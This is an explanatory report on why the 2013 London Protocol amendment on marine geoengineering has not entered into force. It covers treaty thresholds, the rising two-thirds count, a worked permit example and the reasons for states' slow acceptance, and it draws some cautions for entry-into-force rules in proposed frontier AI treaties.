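# The stalled 2013 London Protocol amendment on marine geoengineering and entry-into-force thresholds for AI treaties

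## How a treaty or an amendment comes to bind states

The London Protocol is a 1996 treaty that restricts the dumping of waste at sea. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, which here means deliberately intervening in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes, for example to counter climate change, in ways that may cause harm. The amendment would require assessments and permits for such projects. It binds no state yet because two-thirds of the parties must first accept it, and by August 2026 only nine of about 55 had done so.

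Some proposed treaties would put frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, under a comparable system of assessment and permits. Any such treaty needs a rule for when it takes effect, and a badly chosen rule could mean that it never does.

Most of the law on how a treaty or an amendment comes to bind states is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. The United States is not a party to it, but most of the Convention's rules apply to all states anyway as customary international law, according to a handbook for treaty negotiators by the University of Eastern Finland (UEF) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

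### From adoption to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a text and then adopt it. At an international conference, adoption takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside a conference, all the participating states must agree. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's substance, but under article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the provisions on how states consent and when the treaty enters into force apply from adoption.

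Signature comes next for most new treaties. A treaty can make signature binding, but most multilateral treaties also require ratification. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency and home of the London Protocol, explains in *Conventions* that ratification dates from a time of slow communications, when governments wanted to check that their envoys had kept to their instructions. States now use the time between signature and ratification to pass the necessary legislation. A signatory does not have to carry out the treaty's specific duties during this time. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the state can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

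A state usually expresses its consent to be bound through ratification, acceptance or approval, which all have the same legal effect. The term a state uses mostly reflects its domestic procedure. For example, Japan "accepted" the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the Czech Republic "approved" it. A state that did not sign in time can accede, which also makes it a party.

The consent takes effect internationally when the state deposits its instrument, a signed document, with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The state is then a contracting state, and it becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for it. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* warns against calling it a "signatory" in between, because the term is so loose. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention applies at this stage too, so the state must not defeat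 the treaty's object and purpose. But this duty holds only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and the Convention sets no number of years. A state that accepted the 2013 amendment early on could plausibly argue that the delay has released it from the duty.

A treaty's full obligations begin when it enters into force. Parties must then perform the treaty in good faith (article 26) and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (article 27). Treaties normally enter into force thirty days to twelve months after the last necessary deposit. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, this delay gives states time to legislate and the depositary time to notify everyone.

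Even then, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. Aust, in *Entry into force*, calls the contrary belief a common misconception, "even among diplomats". For a state that consents later, the treaty enters into force on a separate date.

States that do not want to wait can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force (article 25). This commitment is easier to leave. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, whereas a state that has ratified a treaty in force can generally withdraw only under the treaty's own rules.

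### The four kinds of threshold

If the negotiators set no condition for entry into force, article 24 requires every negotiating state to consent. The United Nations handbook reports that this default had never applied to any of the more than 500 treaties then deposited with the UN Secretary-General, because universal participation is so difficult to achieve. Drafters set a threshold instead, and the handbook gives examples of all four kinds.

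| Kind of threshold | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A set number of states consent | The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) needed 40 |
| Fraction of the parties | A set share of the existing parties accept | An amendment to the Convention against Torture (1984) needs two-thirds |
| Named states | Every state on a list consents | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) needs 44 listed states |
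| Share of the activity (weighted) | The consenting states account for a set share of the regulated activity, alone or together with a number of states | The Kyoto Protocol (1997) needed 55 parties, among them developed countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |

Fixed thresholds range from two ratifications, the default for labour conventions described in the International Labour Organization's *Entry into force*, to sixty for the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. They are simple to apply, but they can be met regardless of which states join. If a test ban needed only forty ratifications, forty states without nuclear reactors could bring it into force. The drafters of the test-ban treaty avoided this by requiring ratification by all 44 listed states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and possessed nuclear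 power or research reactors, which gave each of them a veto.

A weighted threshold is more flexible because different combinations of states can meet it, but someone has to measure the activity it is based on. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, required ratifications from at least eleven states or regional organisations representing two-thirds of "estimated global consumption" in 1986, a term it did not define. The Secretary-General therefore announced its entry into force only after the parties had supplied information confirming that they had met the threshold. The Kyoto Protocol fixed its baseline in the text, using figures that the countries had reported by the date of adoption.

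When a treaty sets its threshold as a fraction of the parties, the number of acceptances needed changes with the membership. If the treaty doesn't specify when to count the parties, the UN Secretary-General counts them at the time of acceptance rather than at the time of adoption. The United Nations handbook calls this the "moving target" approach and advises drafters to avoid it by fixing the date. The London Protocol doesn't fix a date. Its depositary is the IMO, so the UN practice is only a guide, but under that practice the amendment needs 37 acceptances from the 55 current parties. Every three states that join the Protocol raise that figure by two, even if they have no interest in geoengineering.

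### Why an amendment starts from a different position

A new treaty starts with no members and binds only the states that choose to join, so its drafters can set a low threshold for entry into force. In the text the UK Government published, the London Protocol needed only 26 states, including at least 15 parties to the older London Convention on dumping. Even so, entry into force took from November 1996 to March 2006, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

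An amendment changes a treaty that its parties have already consented to. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention gives every contracting state the right to take part in negotiating the amendment, and the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it.

Under article 21 of the London Protocol, two-thirds of the parties present and voting at a meeting can adopt an amendment to the treaty's articles, but it enters into force only after two-thirds of all parties have deposited instruments of acceptance. A party that does nothing therefore has no effect on adoption but counts against entry into force. Article 21 does not provide for signature, so under the wording of article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a party that votes for an amendment has no obligation under it, not even to refrain from defeating its purpose, until it deposits an acceptance.

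Amending the Protocol takes more states (37) than bringing it into force did (26), which is typical of older maritime treaties. IMO notes that under two-thirds rules, amendments normally needed more acceptances than the original convention had, and that long delays followed. It gives the example of the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted six amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974, they replaced the convention with a new one that incorporated the changes.

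All of these were opt-in amendments, which bind only the states that accept them, and only after enough states have accepted. The new SOLAS introduced an opt-out method, also called tacit acceptance, for most of its technical annexes. Under this method, an amendment binds every party after a fixed period except those that object in time, so inaction favours the change. IMO reports that these amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

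The London Protocol uses both methods. Amendments to its existing technical annexes take effect 100 days after adoption for every party that has not declared itself unable to accept them. Parties adopted one such amendment on 2 November 2006, and it took effect on 10 February 2007. A new annex, however, has to go through the opt-in procedure, and an annex amendment that is related to an amendment to the articles cannot take effect until the amendment to the articles does.

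Opt-out rules also differ in what an objection does. Under the London Protocol, an objection exempts only the state that makes it. SOLAS sets a threshold at which objections block the amendment for every party: either more than a third of the parties object, or the parties that object own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

Governments keep the opt-in method for important changes because, according to the United Nations handbook, they are generally reluctant to be bound by amendments they have not accepted, and automatic amendments can cause domestic legal difficulties. As a result, two sets of rules operate under one treaty, with the old text still governing relations between a party that has accepted the amendment and one that has not. This occasionally leads to absurd results. When a 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child enlarged its expert committee from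 ten members to eighteen, a strict reading would have given the committee ten members for some parties and eighteen for the rest, but the parties treated the amendment as binding on all of them. A duty to require permits can still work when it binds only some parties, though operators may move to states not bound by it.

### What a threshold is for, and whom it can hold back

One of the two main reasons states set a threshold is to protect early joiners from bearing duties alone. A government that restricts its own companies while their competitors carry on bears a large share of the cost for a small share of the benefit. A threshold lets it commit now but take on the duties only once enough others have committed. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014) argues that thresholds are highest on issues where states have most to fear from free riders, though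 it is an undergraduate paper and so modest evidence.

The second purpose is to ensure that the agreement covers enough of the activity to work. A climate treaty without large emitters would do little for the climate, and an institution without money cannot operate. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* (2025), from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, describes a threshold for a planned advisory centre on investment disputes that combines a minimum number of members with a minimum sum of expected contributions.

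The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, found in 2001 that the threat of having no agreement at all is not credible in the vast majority of cases, so a high minimum for entry into force is unlikely to pressure reluctant states into joining.

A high threshold can also keep willing states unbound. The 2013 amendment would bind only the parties that accept it, so the others do not need the two-thirds rule to protect them. Yet because too few parties have accepted it, the nine that have are not bound by it, even towards one another. A threshold of nine would already have put those states under mutual obligations, though perhaps over very little marine geoengineering.

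Commodity agreements have repeatedly struggled to meet their entry-into-force thresholds because they require the participation of countries with large shares of both exports and imports. Of the six international cocoa agreements concluded from 1972 onwards, five had never definitively entered into force when the United Nations handbook appeared. The sixth, concluded in 2001, provided that if its threshold was not met by September 2002, the governments that had consented or had promised provisional application could meet and put it into force among themselves. They did so in London in June 2003.

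Without such a clause, willing states can still legislate at home or agree to apply the amendment provisionally. Under article 41 of the Vienna Convention, two or more parties can also modify a treaty between themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights and duties stay intact, and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Each option requires a new decision by the states concerned, and none brings the original amendment into force.

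The drafters of a frontier AI agreement would have to weigh the same risks. If they set the threshold too low, the first parties might restrict their own developers while the most advanced work continued elsewhere. If they set it too high, a few hold-out states or many indifferent ones could keep the agreement from entering into force for years. The 2013 amendment may show the danger of a high threshold, since the two-thirds rule could have held back a measure that would otherwise be working. But it is also possible that too few governments wanted the measure for it to work under any rule, so it is unclear how much this one case shows about the right threshold for a frontier AI agreement.

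## What the 2013 amendment requires and who has accepted it

### How the amendment came about

The amendment grew out of plans to sell ocean fertilization as a climate service. Ocean fertilization means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. In 2007 Planktos, a Californian company, announced that it would spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. It hoped to earn carbon credits from the resulting bloom. It dropped the plan in early 2008 because it could not raise the money.

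It was unclear whether the London Protocol covered such a project. The Protocol restricts dumping, but its definition of dumping, as published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016), excludes "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", provided that the placement is not contrary to the Protocol's aims. A company that adds iron to the sea to grow plankton is not trying to get rid of the iron, so opponents would have had to show that the project was contrary to the Protocol's aim of protecting the sea from pollution.

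In 2008 the parties to the Protocol and the older London Convention agreed in a joint resolution that, as IMO summarises it, both treaties cover ocean fertilization and states should allow it only as legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a second resolution with a framework for assessing which projects count as research. Neither resolution was legally binding. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company set up by an Indigenous village in British Columbia, released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. It did so although Canada was a party to the Protocol and both resolutions applied to it.

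The parties adopted the amendment on 18 October 2013. Under IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), which contains the text, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply to all parties until the amendment enters into force for those that accept it. Despite the delay, governments have therefore had an agreed, non-binding rule on ocean fertilization since 2010, with much the same content as the amendment. The resolutions also cover more states than the amendment could. According to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024), 101 states belonged to at least one of the two treaties, and 55 of them belonged to the Protocol. The United States belongs only to the Convention.

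The amendment would give the rules legal force. A party that accepted it would have to legislate for permits, and the Protocol's existing duty to prevent and, if necessary, punish violations would extend to marine geoengineering. If two parties could not settle a dispute over what the rules required within twelve months, either could generally take it to arbitration. The amendment would also create a list to which the parties could add other techniques.

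### Which activities the text covers

The amendment defines marine geoengineering broadly. Countering climate change is only one example of a purpose, so a release meant to feed salmon can also qualify. The definition mentions "widespread, long lasting or severe" effects as a special concern, but it also covers interventions with smaller potential harms.

The new rules apply to an activity that meets this definition only if it is listed in annex 4. Under article 6bis, which contains the central duty, parties must not allow anyone to place matter into the sea for a listed activity unless the annex provides for permits. Annex 4 has a single entry, ocean fertilization, which means any human activity whose main intention is to stimulate "primary productivity", in practice the growth of plankton. The entry excludes conventional fish and shellfish farming and artificial reefs. A party may consider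 a permit for ocean fertilization only if it assesses the project as legitimate scientific research. Even if research showed that the method worked, a company could not get a permit to use it commercially until the parties changed annex 4.

IMO's *Marine geoengineering* instead calls annex 4 a "positive list" of permitted methods and states that the amendment prohibits all other marine geoengineering. The wording of article 6bis does not support this, because both the prohibition and the permits apply only to "activities listed in annex 4". For example, ocean alkalinity enhancement, which adds alkaline material so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide, is not on the list, so article 6bis would not restrict it. A government could still treat a project as dumping if it judged the project contrary to the Protocol's aims, but that is the same uncertain argument that Planktos raised in 2007.

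Article 6bis covers matter placed in the sea from vessels, aircraft, platforms and other structures "at sea", so a project that released material through a pipe on the shore would apparently fall outside it. The Protocol's definition of the sea also excludes internal waters, such as harbours and some bays.

The parties have been working for years to lengthen the list of techniques. In 2023 they stated that each of four further techniques had the potential to cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) reports proposals to add three of them: ocean alkalinity enhancement, the use of biomass such as seaweed, and making the sea surface more reflective. The parties were still considering the fourth, marine cloud brightening (spraying sea salt into clouds so that they reflect more sunlight). Dixon, who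 attended for IEAGHG, a research programme on carbon capture and storage, also describes an unresolved debate about whether the parties can amend an amendment that is not yet in force. The slow acceptance is therefore delaying rules on these techniques as well as the rule on fertilization.

Adding a technique should be much easier once annex 4 is part of the Protocol, because the Protocol uses the opt-out method for its existing technical annexes. However, that method may not apply to annex 4, because the 2013 resolution's passage on guidance for listing further activities refers only to article 21, which contains the opt-in rule.

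### An iron experiment, from application to decision

Suppose the amendment is in force and a German institute wants to spread 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over a patch of the South Atlantic. The institute wants to measure how much of the carbon that plankton take up sinks into deep water. Its ship flies the German flag and will load the iron in Bremerhaven.

The institute applies to Germany's designated authority because, under article 9 of the Protocol, the state where the ship loads the material issues the permit. If the ship loaded in a country outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Germany would issue the permit as the flag state. The rules are less clear if the ship loaded in Spain, which is a party to the Protocol but has not accepted the amendment. Spain would have no duty to require a permit, and article 9 makes the flag state responsible only when the ship loads in a country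 outside the Protocol. Germany would still have to apply the amendment to its own ships under article 10. But a ship that loaded in a non-party's port and flew a non-party's flag would need no permit under the Protocol to work on the high seas.

The authority first checks whether annex 4 covers the project and allows a permit for it. To do this, it needs a full description of the purpose, the working practices and any waste at each stage. An iron release meant to make plankton grow is clearly ocean fertilization. If the institute's description is too poor for a proper assessment, the authority must refuse the permit.

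The authority then has to decide whether the project is legitimate scientific research. Annex 5 sets out general criteria, and the 2010 framework is the specific test for ocean fertilization, to be applied "with utmost caution". The institute should state its hypotheses, methods, scale, timing and location, and explain why it cannot get the answer another way. Other scientists review the proposal. The institute also needs funding for the whole programme before it starts, and should commit to publishing the results and releasing the data.

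Commercial motives weigh heavily against a proposal at this stage. Economic interests should not influence the experiment's design or outcome, and nobody should gain financially from it directly. The institute may still pay contractors and hold patents that earn money later. A company proposing the same release to sell carbon credits would very probably be refused here, however good its science.

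If the project qualifies as research, the authority assesses its likely effects. It examines conditions at the site and the amount, toxicity and persistence of the iron compound, including whether it builds up in living things. The result is an "Impact Hypothesis", a short statement of the expected consequences, including any in other countries' waters. The authority can then use this statement to approve the project, reject it or suggest changes.

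Under paragraph 18 of annex 5, the authority must stop considering a project if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects. This could be the hardest condition for a genuine experiment to meet, because scientists often go to sea to find out those effects, and annex 5 lists understanding a technique's impacts as a reason for research. A strict authority could use paragraph 18 to refuse almost any large experiment, while a lenient one could accept a rough prediction with careful monitoring.

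Currents might carry the effects towards other countries, such as South Africa. Germany should notify any state that could be affected, and it must consult stakeholders before it makes a final decision. It should also seek the consent of all countries with jurisdiction or interests in the region. But annex 5 doesn't make that consent a condition for the permit, so Germany could still approve the experiment if South Africa objected, provided it had carried out the consultation. Germany should also consider advice from independent international experts, and IMO (2024) reports that the parties have agreed to set up a roster of them.

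Germany can issue the permit only once the assessment and consultation are complete, the risk management and monitoring plans are ready, and the project keeps pollution to a minimum "as far as practicable". If something is missing, the authority must ask for more information or refuse. The permit would specify the type and source of the iron, the location, the method and the reporting duties. The institute would measure conditions before the release and monitor an untreated area for comparison. If the effects differed from the Impact Hypothesis, the institute might have to stop, and Germany could change or revoke the permit.

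Germany must publish the assessment and the permit at the time of the decision or shortly afterwards and report them to the treaty's secretariat at the IMO, which informs the other parties. No international body approves or refuses the project. The amendment relies on national authorities to apply a common standard, and some will judge research that their own governments pay for. The Protocol does not apply to warships or other vessels with sovereign immunity, although each state must ensure that its own such vessels act consistently with the treaty's purpose.

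### The nine acceptances and the moving target

This procedure does not bind any state yet, and will not until sixty days after acceptances reach the two-thirds threshold. The United Kingdom was the first to accept, in June 2016, more than two and a half years after adoption. On 9 August 2026, *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed nine acceptances, the same nine that IMO lists.

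People who follow the treaty calculate the two-thirds threshold from its current membership. IEAGHG's *Slow progress again on ratification of the London Convention’s export amendment* took two-thirds of "the now 50 Parties" for a 2009 amendment on carbon dioxide exports, which needs the same majority. It gave the result as 33, but the correct figure is 34 because 33 falls just short of two-thirds. In November 2025 Dixon wrote that the 2013 amendment needed 37 of 55 parties. Neither statement is an IMO ruling, but both match UN practice.

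The figure of 55 is slightly out of date. The Dutch Treaty Database's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* lists 56 parties, most recently Croatia, which joined in May 2025. Two-thirds of 56 is 37.3, so the amendment needs 38 acceptances.

The table shows the position at adoption and after each acceptance. It includes new parties from the day they deposited their instruments, about thirty days before the Protocol began to bind them.

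| Event | Date | Parties | Threshold | Acceptances | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 18 October 2013 | 43 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 24 June 2016 | 47 | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Finland | 9 October 2017 | 50 | 34 | 2 | 32 |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2018 | 50 | 34 | 3 | 31 |
| Norway | 12 November 2018 | 51 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| Estonia | 7 February 2019 | 51 | 34 | 5 | 29 |
| Germany | 5 March 2020 | 53 | 36 | 6 | 30 |
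| Australia | 28 October 2024 | 55 | 37 | 7 | 30 |
| Denmark | 7 May 2025 | 55 | 37 | 8 | 29 |
| Croatia | 13 May 2025 | 56 | 38 | 9 | 29 |

After nearly thirteen years and nine acceptances, the amendment is still 29 short of the number it needs to enter into force, the same gap as on the day of adoption. Thirteen states have joined the Protocol since then, which raised the threshold by nine and offset the nine acceptances. If both trends continued, the amendment would never enter into force.

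Finland and Croatia each accepted the amendment on the day it joined the Protocol. Finland's joining raised the threshold from 33 to 34 and Croatia's raised it from 37 to 38, so neither acceptance reduced the shortfall. This was partly due to rounding. Three states that joined and accepted together would reduce the shortfall by one, because they would add three acceptances and raise the threshold by only two.

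Even if the parties had fixed the threshold at 29 in 2013 and let later members count towards it, the amendment would still need 20 more acceptances, so the rising threshold is not the main obstacle. A fixed threshold would only have ensured that each acceptance brought the amendment closer to entry into force. Newer parties have accepted the amendment at about the same rate as older ones. Two of the thirteen newer parties have done so (15 per cent), compared with seven of the original 43 (16 per cent).

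Support is also narrow. Eight of the nine accepting states are European, and the other is Australia. Canada, where the 2012 release caused the controversy, has not accepted the amendment, and neither have China, Japan, France or any party in Africa or Latin America. No state accepted it between March 2020 and October 2024. For the amendment to enter into force now, 29 of the 47 remaining parties would have to accept it, if no other state joined the Protocol.

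The parties have started to treat the delay as a problem. At their 2024 meeting, Germany called the treaty's small membership and the low acceptance rate of its amendments a weakness, according to the London Convention and London Protocol report. The parties then set up a group, led by Chile and Germany, to increase ratifications of the Protocol and its amendments. In 2025 they drew up a work plan for this, IMO reports. New members can raise the number of acceptances the amendment needs, so the two goals conflict unless most of those members also accept it. Thailand, which told the 2024 meeting it was preparing to join, would be the 57th party and leave the threshold at 38, but each of the next two states to join would raise it by one.

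Among existing parties, Switzerland told the same meeting that it was considering accepting the 2013 amendment, and South Africa said it was considering putting all the Protocol's amendments into national law together. Neither had accepted the 2013 amendment by August 2026. The parties scheduled their next meeting for October 2026, with marine geoengineering again on the agenda.

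## Why so few states have accepted the amendment

The parties have not settled on an explanation. When they set up the group on raising acceptances in 2024, they asked it to find out why states had not accepted the amendment, sort the barriers into categories, look for regional patterns and report on its progress within a year, according to the London Convention and London Protocol report of that meeting. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, which followed the parties' October 2025 meeting, mentions their work plan for raising ratifications but does not name the barriers. No state accepted the amendment in the nine months after that meeting.

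In the 2024 debate on marine geoengineering, no delegation said it had decided against the amendment. The evidence on why so few states have accepted it is therefore mostly indirect. It consists of governments' statements about their own procedures, their arguments in related debates, and the list of states that have accepted (eight in Europe, plus Australia).

The United States belongs only to the older London Convention, so it cannot accept the amendment, and its absence does not affect the two-thirds count. It still speaks at the joint meetings of the two treaties, and an American official chaired the 2024 meeting.

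### Domestic legislation

Governments usually have to change their law before they can accept the amendment. Denmark told the 2024 meeting that it had to amend its legislation first. It planned to present the bill to parliament in early November 2024, and it accepted the amendment in May 2025. Australia also changed its legislation. South Africa explained that it was considering all the amendments together to avoid changing its law piecemeal.

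These are the most direct statements any party has made about what acceptance involves. They show that legislation causes delay, but Denmark took only about six months to go from bill to acceptance. The amendment has been open for thirteen years, so most governments could have completed the process by now if they had wanted to.

Some parties have accepted another amendment to the London Protocol but not this one. By October 2024, twelve parties had accepted the 2009 amendment on carbon dioxide exports, and five of them (Belgium, Iran, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland) have not accepted the 2013 amendment. France told the 2024 meeting that it had finished the administrative procedure for the 2009 amendment and expected parliament to finish its part in 2025, and Japan said that it was also working on acceptance. Neither reported any step towards accepting the 2013 amendment. Germany, by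 contrast, accepted the 2013 amendment in 2020 and started to legislate for the 2009 one only in 2024.

Governments with working legislatures and experienced ministries seem to be delayed by the need for a new law mainly because the amendment is a low priority. Their legislatures can postpone a bill indefinitely if nobody is pressing for it.

### Limited administrative capacity

Other parties may face more basic difficulties. Nigeria told the 2024 meeting that some parties faced capacity limits and language barriers, and needed continued help if ratifications were to increase. Solomon Islands, which had joined the Protocol only the month before, said it still had to review its domestic laws to reflect the Protocol's existing obligations, and would work with international bodies to build the capacity to do so.

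The treaty's reporting record supports this explanation. Parties have to report the dumping permits they issue, but when the Protocol's compliance group met in October 2024, only 42 per cent of the parties to the London Convention and Protocol had reported for 2021, and 30 per cent for 2022. Fifty-one parties, about half of the combined membership, were listed as not having reported between 2018 and 2022. The group attributed this to differences in staff, money, awareness and experience, and found that language was a problem for many countries. After failing to reach non-reporting countries remotely, it decided to approach them over coffee at the meetings.

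If fewer than half of the members report, it is unsurprising that two-thirds have not taken on the harder task of passing a law and running a permit system. However, the figures cover both treaties, and neither Nigeria nor Solomon Islands was speaking specifically about the 2013 amendment.

Limited capacity alone cannot explain the stall either. It could explain why no state in Africa or Latin America has accepted the amendment, but not why Canada, France, Japan and South Korea have not. South Africa and Chile have not accepted it either, although they are among the parties most involved in the treaty's work on marine geoengineering. South Africa co-leads the scientific correspondence group on the subject, and Chile co-leads the group meant to persuade others to accept the amendment.

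### Little activity to regulate

Another possible reason is that most parties have no marine geoengineering to regulate, so a permit system would have no applicants. This is an inference, since no delegation gave it as a reason in 2024. The meeting's official report records information about current projects from only three delegations: the United States, Canada and Germany.

Acceptance also does little for a state worried about other countries' projects. The state can already restrict such projects in its own waters through national law, and its acceptance would not bind other states whose ships work outside those waters. At the 2025 meeting, some parties raised concerns about the environmental, social and economic effects of marine geoengineering on developing countries, especially the least developed countries and small island states. Such concerns give a state reason to want other governments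 to accept the amendment, but only a weak reason to accept it itself.

The pattern of acceptances gives this explanation little support, however. Estonia and Croatia accepted the amendment, though neither is among the countries with reported projects. Canada has not accepted it, despite the 2012 iron release and new projects on its Atlantic coast. Germany accepted even though its research institutes work in this field, so the idea that countries with active projects have more to lose from restrictions does not explain the pattern well either. The amount of activity in a country predicts little about whether it accepts, but a lack of activity may still explain why dozens of governments have never given the amendment any attention.

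### Resolutions that already ask for restraint

The parties also have less need for the amendment because their 2008 and 2010 resolutions already ask governments to confine ocean fertilization to research. In 2022, IMO reports, the parties encouraged one another to apply annex 5, the amendment's assessment framework, while the amendment awaits entry into force. In 2023 they extended the research-only principle to other techniques, stating that activities other than legitimate scientific research "should be deferred", according to IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*. A government that wants restraint can therefore point to an agreed international position without accepting the amendment.

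A state can also put the amendment into its own law before it enters into force. In 2023 the parties' legal group considered whether states needed a formal agreement on provisional application first. Its findings are in the London Convention and London Protocol's *Draft background paper on provisional application of the 2013 LP amendment* (2023), on which the group had not reached consensus. Japan's proposed text compared the two pending amendments. The 2009 amendment permits carbon dioxide exports that the Protocol otherwise prohibits, so a state that acted on it early would breach the treaty unless the parties had first agreed to provisional application. The 2013 amendment adds restrictions, and a state can restrict its own operators at any time.

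If Japan is right, any government can do what the amendment requires without waiting for other states to accept it and bring it into force, so it has one less reason to press them to accept.

Canada wrote that provisional application would make the amendment binding on the states that agreed to it and give them a clear incentive to start issuing permits. But it also said that this could delay entry into force if parties decided that provisional application "was enough" and never went on to accept the amendment. The resolutions, which commit governments to even less, could have the same effect, though Canada did not make that point. The parties have not adopted provisional application for this amendment, so Canada's prediction is untested.

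At the 2024 meeting, the United Kingdom called a resolution "a binding document". Japan replied, in effect, that resolutions are not legally binding and that the proper way to create new obligations is to adopt an amendment and have the parties accept it. If states skipped the amendment because they thought the resolutions were enough, we would expect Japan to have accepted it and the United Kingdom not to have. But the United Kingdom was the first to accept, and Japan has not done so. This is some evidence against substitution as the main cause, although it covers only two states, and both were discussing a new draft resolution rather than the earlier ones.

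### A list that covers only ocean fertilization

Commercial interest has largely moved to techniques that annex 4 does not list. Most of the projects that delegations described in 2024 involved adding alkaline material to seawater or sinking seaweed and other biomass. Only one, a research proposal from a consortium called Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, involved fertilization. This gives governments with limited time a reason to work on other things.

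The parties have been trying to deal with this since 2022, but their efforts have created another difficulty. Their legal group prepared three options for the 2024 meeting. Option 1 was to postpone any new amendment until the 2013 one had entered into force, and Option 2 was to replace the 2013 amendment with a new one. Delegations also discussed amending the 2013 text while it was still pending, so that it would cover more techniques when it took effect.

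The London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) also includes a way around the amendment, a draft resolution on how the two treaties already apply. The draft covered alkalinity enhancement, biomass sinking and reflective particles on the sea surface. One version of its main clause would have declared any use of these techniques outside legitimate research contrary to the treaties' aims. Such projects would then have lost their exemption from the definition of dumping and become subject to the dumping rules, which are in force. But the drafters left most of the operative verbs open ("decide", "agree" or "affirm"), and an optional opening would have made the whole text a voluntary recommendation.

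The table sets the positions that eight delegations took in 2024 beside their record on the 2013 amendment.

| Delegation | Accepted the 2013 amendment? | Changing it before entry into force | The draft resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, 2016 | Against; preferred option 1 | Against discussing it yet |
| Finland | Yes, 2017 | Against option 2; bring the 2013 text into force first | No stated position |
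| Netherlands | Yes, 2018 | No objection | For developing it further |
| Germany | Yes, 2020 | No stated position | For; called it timely |
| Sweden | No | Against; focus on entry into force | No stated position |
| China | No | Preferred option 1 in principle | No stated position |
| Japan | No | Raised questions about the legal effects | Only as a voluntary recommendation |
| United States | Not a party to the Protocol | No stated position | Against for now; define the techniques first |

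The United Kingdom warned that amending a pending amendment would cause confusion and might become a barrier to further acceptances. Finland did not want states that had already accepted to have to revise their approvals. Both worried that an unstable text would discourage governments from committing to it. A government that has not yet accepted may also wait if it expects the list to change, so that it can legislate once, for the final version. South Africa's wish to avoid piecemeal changes is consistent with this, although it was speaking of amendments the parties have already adopted. No delegation said it was delaying acceptance until the list was longer.

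Sweden argued that the parties should concentrate on bringing the 2013 amendment into force, although it has not accepted the amendment.

The narrow list of techniques may have reduced support for the amendment in recent years, but acceptances were slow well before its scope became a subject of debate. Only six states had accepted it by 2022, nine years after adoption, when the parties began their work on other techniques. Three more have accepted it since.

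At their 2024 meeting, the parties adopted neither a resolution nor an amendment, and they decided that amending the 2013 text was not a priority for that session. In 2025, marine geoengineering took up more of the meeting than any other topic, according to Dixon. The parties agreed to try again to draft a resolution, to identify options for listing new techniques, and to consider regulating each technique separately. They were due to return to several of these tasks in 2026.

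### Disagreement over commercial carbon removal

The parties also disagree about whether companies should be removing carbon dioxide at sea for profit. Germany told the 2024 meeting that, given the current state of knowledge, large-scale or commercial use of these techniques was not justifiable. The United Kingdom stressed the need for safe ways to remove carbon dioxide at scale and supported "legitimate innovation" in marine technologies. The United States wanted any resolution worded so that it would not prejudice later decisions on uses beyond research. Its national research strategy of November 2024 gives private funding "a key role" in advancing the field, as the legal scholar Romany Webb notes in Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*. (The abbreviation stands for marine carbon dioxide removal.)

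Annex 5 of the amendment puts limits on economic interests. In 2025, twelve years after adopting those limits, the parties agreed to discuss what they imply and to seek a common interpretation. A government with a carbon removal industry might reasonably want to know how the limits will be interpreted before it accepts the amendment.

Groups outside government have lobbied against further rules. Days before the 2024 meeting, Ocean Visions' *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) urged the parties to take no action on the draft resolution, arguing that the resolution would harm the growing work on marine carbon removal. Several delegations rejected this and said the treaties' work was meant to enable legitimate research. They also complained that the statement's first version gave the impression that more than 400 scientists had signed it. Several listed scientists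 from Germany and Canada publicly denied signing, and Ocean Visions revised the text.

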